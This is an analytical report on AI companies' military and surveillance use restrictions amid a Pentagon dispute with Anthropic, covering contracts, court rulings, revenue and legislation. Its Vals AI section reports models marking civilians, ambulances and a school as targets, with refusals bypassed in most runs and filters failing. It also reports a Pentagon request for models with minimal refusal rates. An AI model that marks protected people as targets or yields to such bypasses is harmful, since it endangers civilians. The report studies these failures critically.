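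Anthropic also announced exceptions to its usage policy in June 2024, letting selected government agencies use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence. Two competitors had relaxed their limits for national-security customers under the same Democratic administration, which suggests that the market mattered more than any one president.

Meta's policy for Llama, a group of models that anyone can download, banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 the company said it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. This created an exception for approved users but left the general ban in place.

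Politics probably did influence Meta, but in a different way. Three days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an older Llama model to build a military tool. Meta had a strong interest in showing both parties in Washington that freely available models could also help the United States. It made the announcement before the election was decided, so it was not responding to the result. Because Meta gives Llama away, sales to the Pentagon were a less obvious motive for it than for OpenAI.

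### Google drops its pledge

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to build weapons or technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". On 4 February 2025 it removed the section containing both promises. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but do not rule out any particular use.

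Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

The change came 15 days after Trump's inauguration, and Google had a lot to fear from the new administration. In August 2024 a judge had ruled that the company held an illegal monopoly in internet search, and the Justice Department was asking him to break up part of it. A concession on military work might have earned some goodwill from the administration.

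But Google had been rebuilding its military business for years. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Google's competitors had also relaxed their rules before the election. Mistral, a French developer with much less to fear from Washington, announced a partnership with the European defence company Helsing less than a week after Google changed its principles. The comparison is rough because Mistral was not dropping a similar pledge, but it shows that AI developers had reasons to seek defence work without pressure from Trump.

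Google would probably have dropped the pledge eventually under either party. Trump's return to office may have affected the timing or made the change easier to defend. No public document shows that an official asked Google to drop it.

### Moderation and diversity

Political fear better explains Meta's changes to content moderation. In a book published in September 2024, Trump warned that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in the election. Two months after Trump won, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. He called the election "a cultural tipping point". Trump said "probably" when a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats.

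Trump had an interest in seeming powerful, so his answer proves little. Zuckerberg also had his own reasons for the change. In August 2024 he had told a House committee that he regretted not speaking out against pressure from the Biden administration over COVID-19 posts. Meta chose to replace fact-checking with a system already running on Elon Musk's X, in which users add notes to misleading posts. But Zuckerberg linked the new policy to the election, and the Federal Trade Commission was about to take Meta to trial in an antitrust case. He may well have wanted to change the rules for years, and Trump's victory may have made doing so safer and more useful.

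In February 2025, OpenAI revised the document that describes how its models should behave. It put more weight on "intellectual freedom" and instructed the models not to avoid controversial subjects. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the Trump administration and said the change reflected its long-standing belief in giving users more control. The timing fits either explanation, and no published internal documents show why OpenAI made the change.

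In an internal message about its diversity targets, Google told staff that, as a federal contractor, it was reviewing its programmes in light of recent court decisions and executive orders. Two weeks earlier, Trump had ordered contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes. The message and its timing are some evidence that Google was responding at least partly to a formal rule. Meta ended its programmes before that order and cited a changing "legal and policy landscape", so its decision is closer to complying in advance.

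Fear of the government does not explain all of these retreats. Walmart, which depends far less on federal contracts than a defence supplier does, cut back its diversity policies in November 2024 after pressure from a conservative activist. Some companies with a lot to lose also refused to change. Apple was exposed to Trump's tariffs because it imports most of its iPhones, but it urged its shareholders to reject a proposal to end its diversity programmes, and they did so by a large majority in February 2025. Eight months later it removed ICEBlock on the day officials contacted it, which suggests that a company that has resisted general political pressure can still give in to a direct demand.

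## What did the pressure cost the vendor and the government?

Anthropic says the government's measures put billions of dollars of its revenue at risk, but its sales more than doubled in the quarter after the measures began. The government had to start replacing a product that some of its agencies still wanted. Both costs are hard to measure, because Anthropic's losses depend on sales it might otherwise have made, and there appears to be no public total for the government's replacement work.

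### Anthropic's estimate of its losses

Most of the evidence comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised in August. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the measures, and investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors began to review how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute over military uses.

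Anthropic predicted that it would lose several billion dollars in 2026, including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. This was a worst case, in which the company could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. The March injunction blocked the broadest measures, so the actual loss was probably much smaller.

Anthropic still puts its losses from missed business in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report from November. No court has awarded the company damages. Unnamed insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) predicted that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years.

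Anthropic sounded much calmer when addressing customers. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 5 March, said the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. The company had an interest in reassuring customers and in showing a court how badly it was suffering, but this statement is compatible with its forecast to the court. Amodei was describing the Pentagon's letter, which covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The forecast also included the effects of Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

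Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public. Nearly all of a multibillion-dollar loss would therefore have to come from private companies that were afraid to keep buying Claude, or that Hegseth had forbidden to do so.

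The ban could also have hurt Anthropic's funding. The day after Hegseth's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have to sell their stakes in the company. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*, some investors worried that the refusal made Anthropic look hostile and anti-American, while others pointed out that little of its revenue came from the government.

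Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "material revenue losses" from the dispute, and said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list many risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so these warnings are weak evidence that the losses had happened.

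### Growth and the stock-market listing

Anthropic's sales were running at more than $19 billion a year on 3 March, the day Hegseth signed the two designations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put the figure at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and roughly $14 billion a few weeks before the designations.

Revenue kept growing afterwards. It reached about $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, and totaled $33.24 billion from January to September, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. These figures imply just under $5 billion in the first quarter and about $11.5 billion in the second.

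Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company priced them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17. It raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Two of the investors that might have had to sell their stakes in February bought more shares.

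At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly four times its valuation in a funding round that February. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* gives its value at the end of the first day of trading as about $1.3 trillion counting only shares already issued, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue.

The figures show that customers did not abandon Anthropic in large numbers and that investors still gave it an enormous amount of money despite the dispute. But the measures may still have done harm. Demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, drove much of the growth, and the company might have grown faster without the dispute.

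The D.C. Circuit suggested in April that refusing the Pentagon might have helped the company. In the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store. They also quoted a trade article suggesting that the lost $200 million might prove Silicon Valley's "best marketing spend" for years.

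App downloads in the days after a dramatic news story are poor evidence of what large businesses will buy over several years. The same judges accepted that Anthropic had documented some potentially significant losses, and added that it could not recover this money from the government even if it won.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon planned to phase out Claude over six months. Its chief information officer reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" and required officials who wanted one to show that they had no workable alternative.

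Some contractors needed about as long as the Pentagon to replace Claude. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that some companies would need at least six months of development and training to reach the same level of security without it. According to the brief, many had found no viable substitute for some of the work they did with Claude, and in practice the Pentagon wanted contractors to start complying within days or weeks.

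The trade associations opposed the designation, so they had a reason to emphasise the cost. But the Pentagon's own timetable also suggests that replacement was slow. Contractors pay for the replacement first, and some will probably try to recover the money by raising prices. The Pentagon may also have had to accept weaker tools for a while, since insiders cited by Axios thought rival models could need months to perform nearly as well as Claude in warfare.

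The pressure also affected civilian agencies. On 2 March the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause work it funded if they were using Claude.

### The government's continued interest in Mythos

Five weeks after the designations, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no charge to national-security customers. On 17 April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive". News outlets reported at about that time that the White House budget office was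 preparing rules to let agencies use the model.

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos by then. According to TechNet, the FASCSA determination covered all of Anthropic's products, so the Pentagon had not distinguished between a tool for finding flaws in software and a model inside a weapons system. Officials could still argue that the first is less dangerous, and that the Pentagon could safely use it while removing the second.

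Trump's position softened too. He thought Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to a 21 April CNBC headline cited in the same brief. Mint reported that he had dinner with Amodei around the end of September.

In early September, Lutnick and Michael publicly disagreed about whether the government trusted Anthropic. Lutnick explained that the company had "done what we asked". He had imposed the export controls in June, so he was probably referring to the new safeguard and not to the Pentagon's demand. Curi reported that Anthropic had also given co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its relations with the White House after personality clashes involving Amodei.

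The disagreement creates a problem for suppliers. A software company that hears the commerce secretary praise Anthropic might build Claude into a new product, then find it cannot sell the product to the Pentagon.

### Would other suppliers stay away?

In their October brief, 17 former national-security officials argued that the designation would hurt the government by discouraging other AI companies. The signers included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They wrote that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, MeriTalk reported. They also warned that the government could lose access to advanced AI while competing with China, and cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as an example of what it might miss.

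In a related argument in April, the trade associations told the court that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

A company that fears a designation could stop selling to the government, or keep selling and drop its safeguards. Losing a supplier would clearly hurt the Pentagon. Getting safeguards dropped is partly what the Pentagon wanted, so it counts as a harm only to those who think the safeguards are useful. Large developers have shown little sign of leaving so far, since xAI, OpenAI and Google all pursued Pentagon work during the dispute. Smaller companies that quietly decide not to bid would be much harder to notice.

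The Pentagon argues that relying on an unreliable supplier does more harm than replacing it. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's refusal could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, noting that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for regular updates and that making the military prolong its use of Claude would be a "substantial judicial imposition" on military operations. The majority that upheld the designation in September also accepted the concern about reliability.

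This is a strong argument where lives depend on a system. Six months of extra programming is worth it to avoid a failure in combat, if the risk of failure is real. But the argument does not justify the costs at civilian agencies. Nor does it address the former officials' concern about the companies that watched what happened to Anthropic, because removing Claude from a weapons system does nothing to reassure those companies.

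### An illustrative calculation

A vendor should keep a restriction if it is worth more than the expected loss from keeping it. That expected loss is the probability that the government carries out its threat, multiplied by what the vendor would lose if it did.

The numbers below are illustrative, except for the $200 million contract, which comes from the Anthropic dispute. Suppose a vendor values a restriction at $500 million, both because it wants to prevent the harm the restriction guards against and because it would lose the trust of some customers and staff if it dropped the restriction.

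The government first threatens to cancel a contract worth $200 million over two years. Any customer can stop buying, so the vendor puts the probability of cancellation at 90%. The expected loss is $180 million, and the vendor keeps the restriction.

The government then threatens to forbid all defence contractors to deal with the vendor. The vendor earns $20 billion a year, a tenth of it from companies that also have defence contracts, so it could lose $4 billion over two years. The vendor thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will take this drastic step, which makes the expected loss $2 billion, so the vendor should give in.

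A court can reverse that result. If the vendor's lawyers see an 80% chance that a judge would quickly block the ban, the probability that it takes effect and lasts falls from 50% to 10%. A judge would not help with the cancelled contract, because the government may choose its own supplier. The government could also be less likely to carry out either threat if it needs the product. The table assumes that this need halves each probability.

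| Threat | Loss | Expected loss | If a court would probably block it | If the government needs the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled contract | $200 million | $180 million | $180 million | $90 million |
| Ban on dealings with defence contractors | $4 billion | $2 billion | $400 million | $1 billion |

When a court is likely to act, the ban's expected cost is less than the restriction's value, so the vendor can refuse. But the margin is small, and customers may leave before the judge rules. If customers worth $300 million left permanently in that time, the expected loss would rise by $120 million (50% × 80% × $300 million) to $520 million. That would exceed the restriction's value, and the vendor would do better to give in.

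The calculation also treats a 10% chance of losing $4 billion as equal to a certain loss of $400 million. A company that could not survive the larger loss should be more cautious. In February, Anthropic had to consider that Hegseth's ban might drive away its investors as well as its customers.

A vendor should not rely too heavily on the government's need for its product. Hegseth carried out his threat while the Pentagon still relied on Claude for classified work, and the military could keep using Claude during the phase-out.

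## Which use restrictions survived?

By late November 2026, Anthropic still had both of its restrictions, but the Pentagon had stopped using its models for most purposes. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement had a fairly strong limit on surveillance and weaker ones on weapons and automated decisions. Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed classified contracts, and none appears to have published the terms.

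The table shows each company's limits in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon began asking for "all lawful uses", and a year later. "Reworded" means the company has promised only to respect limits that already exist in law or Pentagon policy.

| Company | Restriction | Autumn 2025 | Late 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | In the policy for Pentagon users | Unchanged, with little Pentagon use left | Kept in the contract |
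| Anthropic | Other limits on weapons and tracking | In the general policy | More detailed, with an exception for governments | Kept only in public policy |
| OpenAI | Domestic surveillance | No classified contract | Ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans | Kept in the contract |
| OpenAI | Autonomous weapons | No classified contract | Ban where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Reworded |
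| OpenAI | High-stakes automated decisions | No classified contract | Ban where the same rules require human approval | Reworded |
| Google | Weapons and surveillance | 2018 pledge already removed | Public ban on autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight" | Unknown, contract secret |
| xAI | None known | None known | None known | Unknown, contract secret |
| Microsoft | None known | None known | None known | Unknown, contract secret |
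| Amazon | None known | None known | None known | Unknown, contract secret |
| Meta | Military use | Ban with an exception for US defence users | No known change | Dropped for US defence users |

### Anthropic keeps two restrictions and loses the business

On the day of its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic said it supported every lawful national-security use of AI apart from "two narrow exceptions" (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026). The second was "fully autonomous weapons". That exception does not rule out a weapon that uses Claude to find targets while a person approves each strike.

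The talks failed, so Anthropic's other concessions apparently never took effect. By November, defence platforms had removed Claude, although some intelligence agencies could still use it, according to a BBC report cited in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. It is unclear which terms apply to the agencies' use.

Anthropic then announced a new usage policy for everyone else on 8 October, which took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) shows that the version in force in the spring banned designing weapons and "weaponization and delivery processes". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now also forbids customers from developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and from putting weapons on drones and other unmanned vehicles.

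The surveillance rules are broad too. Customers may not track a person without consent by monitoring their location, communications or associations, even if they only analyse existing data. Anthropic lists facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management" as examples. In August 2025 Anthropic had already said it restricted surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, so the new text mostly spells out its earlier position.

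As written, these bans cover much more than the two restrictions. The policy would prohibit a company from using Claude to aim a gun, even if a soldier pulled the trigger, and a detective from using it to follow one suspect, even though that isn't mass surveillance.

But the policy makes an exception for governments. Anthropic may sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. One good reason for this clause is that a public-health agency may need answers about dangerous diseases that a general policy would block, as the CDC's experience in 2025 suggests.

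The exception sets no minimum for the restrictions in a government contract. Anthropic's policy does not promise that every such contract will ban mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, so the company could drop either restriction for an agency without changing the published policy. That seems unlikely after what the company gave up to keep them. Still, the public policy is weak evidence of what a government customer may do. The best evidence for the two restrictions remains the California court's finding that the policy for Pentagon users had always contained them.

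### OpenAI's terms, from February to July

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's expulsion and published extracts from the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The company claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's.

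The contract extracts are less strict than the red lines. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The Pentagon agrees not to let the system control autonomous weapons by itself, but only where the law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can change how much the clause covers. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban them. It requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department decides what is appropriate. The department can also change how much the limit on high-stakes decisions covers, because that limit applies only to decisions that already need a person's approval under the same rules.

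OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so its systems must meet the current standards even if the government later weakens them. If that is right, the clauses would be stricter than the law once the law was weakened.

The published wording supports this only in part. The contract gives a date for one document, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which it cites for the testing a weapon must pass before deployment. It gives no date for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a person must be in control. It also refers to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives", which a court could easily read as whatever applies on the day of use. Other parts of the contract may settle the question, but OpenAI has published only extracts.

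### The March amendment

The surveillance clause was the weakest of the three at first. It required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws, and it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But agencies can buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and the ban did not cover purchases made under an internal rule, since the rule would count as a constraint.

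Critics noticed this quickly, and after a public backlash OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Emil Michael. OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new language, which OpenAI published on 2 March. They had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change the next day. Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with personal data bought from companies.

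An analyst might buy the location records of a million phones in Ohio and use a model to work out where each owner sleeps. The February wording might have allowed this if the purchase was lawful. The March wording appears to forbid it. The March wording is also broader than Anthropic's restriction in one respect, because it covers the deliberate tracking of a single American as well as mass surveillance.

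The clause's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", give a government lawyer a weak argument that it bans only illegal surveillance. That reading would make the sentence about purchased data almost redundant. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" narrow the ban more seriously. If the analyst buys phone records from a foreign port and the model also traces the American sailors there, the Pentagon has probably not broken the agreement. Anthropic had warned about this kind of accident.

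OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. This exclusion matters because the NSA does much of the government's electronic surveillance. But the exclusion is easier to reverse than a ban, since the two sides can sign another contract without telling the public.

The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had raised further doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how observers guessed that Altman's guarantees must be weaker than those Anthropic had sought, or even "completely toothless", because Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic similar ones. The guess was nearly right about the weapons clause, but the amended surveillance text is better than the critics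 expected. It improved because of public criticism after the deal, which changed the wording faster than months of negotiation had in Anthropic's case.

### The three limits on 8 July

OpenAI restated its position in July. In OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company listed three "contractual restrictions" in nearly the same words as the red lines of February:

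- no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance
- no use to direct autonomous weapons systems
- no use for high-stakes automated decisions

OpenAI published a longer set of principles on the same day and called the restrictions consistent with them. In the principles, it opposes systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It says people must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other conditions, but do not have to approve each action the system takes.

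The two statements are harder to reconcile than OpenAI suggests. Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to destroy tanks within a ten-kilometre square for two hours, and a model picks each tank without human approval. A flat ban on directing autonomous weapons would rule this out, but the principles might allow it because a person chose the target type, place and time. OpenAI says targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed" but need closer scrutiny.

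The principles go further than the law on surveillance. OpenAI will not support the domestic use of AI to infer identifiable people's sensitive traits and disadvantage them on that basis, or to retaliate against people for exercising their rights. Current law may not forbid every form of the first practice. However, these are the company's own principles, which it says may change with experience, and only the contract binds the Pentagon.

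OpenAI's reasoning for the principles is also quite different from Anthropic's. OpenAI argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. This is close to Hegseth's complaint about vendors with a veto. A company can sincerely hold this view and still refuse some uses, as OpenAI does, but the view makes it harder to defend limits that the law does not already impose.

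OpenAI still presented the three limits as its position in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Limits outside the contract's wording

OpenAI's strongest protection may be technical. The agreement covers only models that run in the cloud, on computers where OpenAI operates its own filters. OpenAI does not supply models for "edge devices", meaning computers inside equipment such as drones. It says fully autonomous weapons would need such a model, so the agreement cannot permit them. It also promises to involve security-cleared engineers and safety researchers in the work.

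This goes further than the law requires, and it gives OpenAI a way of checking that Anthropic never had with Claude Gov. It is less reliable as a permanent barrier to autonomous weapons. A model in a distant data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone by radio. Delays make that impractical for many weapons today, but faster models would shorten them, and a target list drawn up the night before does not need a fast connection.

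Documents that The Intercept (2026) obtained in a freedom-of-information lawsuit show that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a special version of its models with "minimal refusal rates". This request, which concerns how OpenAI trains its models, is more intrusive than an "any lawful use" clause.

OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models that lack safety training or have their "guardrails off". A model with safety training can still accept military work that a public chatbot would decline, because a developer can train it to accept that work and refuse other things. In a June letter to the human-rights group Amnesty, OpenAI (2026) said it designs its commercial models not to help with mass domestic surveillance or persecution. It is not publicly known how much the version for classified work differs.

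### The companies with secret contracts

The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Anthropic. By 1 May it had signed contracts to use models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI on secure systems, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer. If the Pentagon agreed, other developers' contracts may contain similar clauses on weapons and surveillance, but nothing public appears to confirm this. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in all such contracts, so a vendor that kept a stronger restriction would have needed an exception.

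Google has the clearest public position of the four large companies with secret terms. After removing its 2018 pledge, it had no published promise to stay out of weapons work. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company prohibits the use of its AI for unlawful purposes, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". The ban on unlawful uses adds nothing to the law. The limit on autonomous weapons has a qualification that the 2018 pledge lacked, the word "appropriate". The Pentagon's directive depends on the same word, so Google's limit might not exclude anything the Pentagon plans to do.

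xAI has made no comparable statement and did not answer Bloomberg's questions. It also did not take part in the public argument over the two restrictions, so it may have had no limit for the Pentagon to remove.

Microsoft and Amazon differ because they rent out computing power and sell other developers' models as well as their own, so a developer's restrictions can bind their customers even if the cloud company imposes none. Anthropic, for example, applies its usage policy to people who use Claude through a cloud provider. To know which restrictions apply to a classified service, an outsider would need to see the cloud company's contracts with both the Pentagon and the developer.

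Meta made its main change before the dispute, and by November 2024 it was seeking military work, according to Fortune (2024). Its exception for US defence users lifted the restriction for the customers most likely to want it lifted. Meta was not among the companies that signed in the spring, but the military does not need a secure-access contract to run a model that anyone can download.

### Who would notice a breach?

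A written limit has little effect if nobody can tell when a customer breaks it. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov, so it would have learned of a breach only from an official, a contractor or a journalist. Meta has the same problem with any model that runs on somebody else's computers.

OpenAI says its filters and staff let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the red lines. It is more cautious in its July principles, where it accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in some highly sensitive settings. Filters also check only the request, so if an analyst asks a model to sort a list of addresses, OpenAI may be unable to tell whether they belong to suspected foreign agents or to people who attended a protest.

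Even if OpenAI found a breach, it would have few ways to respond. Its staff could not discuss classified work in public. The company says it could terminate the contract, but it knows what happened to Anthropic when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Complaining privately to the department would be safer, and the public would probably never hear about it.

A lawsuit described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) made public the 2025 Pentagon contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The contracts included exercises in which the companies would predict the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment, according to the institute's piece of the same title.

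The obvious independent bodies are the government's own inspectors, the courts and congressional committees, and some of them can see classified records. OpenAI agrees that they should do the work but says it becomes "nearly impossible" when small teams using paper-era methods have to review systems that operate at machine speed. OpenAI sells tools that could help, so it stands to gain from this argument, but the point is still fair because a single analyst with a model can run more searches in a day than an inspector could read in a year.

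### The Vals AI tests

In November 2026 the testing company Vals AI published evidence of how closely public models follow written rules. Two of its researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, tested whether models would mark military targets in images, which several developers forbid. They tested 14 models, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report.

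The study had three main parts. In the first, the researchers ran nearly 400 simulations that asked models to find military targets in drone images made to resemble the war in Ukraine. The images contained civilians and civilian buildings. The second tested whether a model would stop once people had been hurt, using artificial images of civilians before and after a strike. In the third, they showed each model real satellite photographs 32 times, all of Minab, a town in southern Iran.

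For plain requests in the drone tests, the table shows the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target. The figures come from news reports by Albeu and NDTV.

| Developer | Model | Marked at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 78% |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 78% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% |
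| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 6% |

OpenAI's models refused far more often than Anthropic's larger ones, but their refusals were not robust. In other runs, the researchers got GPT-6 Astra to mark a target in 92% of responses and GPT-6.1 Sol in 90%. No automatic filter blocked any request, although the same companies use them against requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

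The models also marked people whom the laws of war protect. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

The Minab photographs showed a primary school next to a military compound. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that they were taken in 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall that had separated the two sites for years. An American strike hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 trials (69%), twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it in response to a plain request.

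These results give little indication of how a real military system would perform. The researchers used commercial models, not the versions made for governments, and left out the legal checks and human review that a military would normally apply. They did not show that Claude or any other model they tested was involved in the strike. Anthropic's spokesperson also pointed out that the test measured Claude's ability to recognise images, not its use in any operation.

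The Vals tests are much better evidence about whether Anthropic's written rules control its public products. The company said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules, called the results unacceptable and said it bans users who do this. It was already developing more safeguards before the report came out. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on 10 September, had described the company's own tests and presented a new classifier, a type of filter, as one way to prevent such misuse. The classifier did not stop the requests in the Vals tests, whether or not it was meant to cover them.

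Anthropic's rules became stricter over the past year, while its models became more willing to choose targets. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Some of those marks may have been correct, since the picture showed a military compound, so the figures measure willingness to choose targets, not error. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Grok thus ended up complying less often than Anthropic's model, even though xAI has no known restriction and Anthropic has the most detailed ban.

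The researchers link Claude's change to a new version of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They say the new version lacks the earlier emphasis on peacefulness and gives more support to national-security work. Anthropic published it on 21 January 2026, during its negotiations with the Pentagon, but there appears to be no public evidence that officials asked for the change. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they could not isolate the constitution's effect because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

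### Putting the restrictions into law

Congress could settle much of this by banning the uses. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever vendor it chose. It would also apply under the clause the Pentagon demanded, because a banned use would no longer be a "lawful use" under any contract.

Neither of the two restrictions appears to be federal law. OpenAI said in July that it supports "legislative efforts" to limit domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but it did not name a bill. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses the company wanted Congress to cover.

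Lawmakers had proposed narrower rules before the dispute. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It would have closed part of the gap that worried Amodei, but an agency could still have used AI to analyse records it already held. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not cover drones or other conventional weapons. Neither became law before that Congress ended.

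A bill that matched Anthropic's restrictions would have to define terms that the company's contract could leave vague. Congress would have to decide how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass", and whether a commander who approves a target type and an area has exercised enough control over a weapon. Unlike a vendor, Congress could also require agencies to keep records of how they use a model and show them to inspectors cleared to read them.
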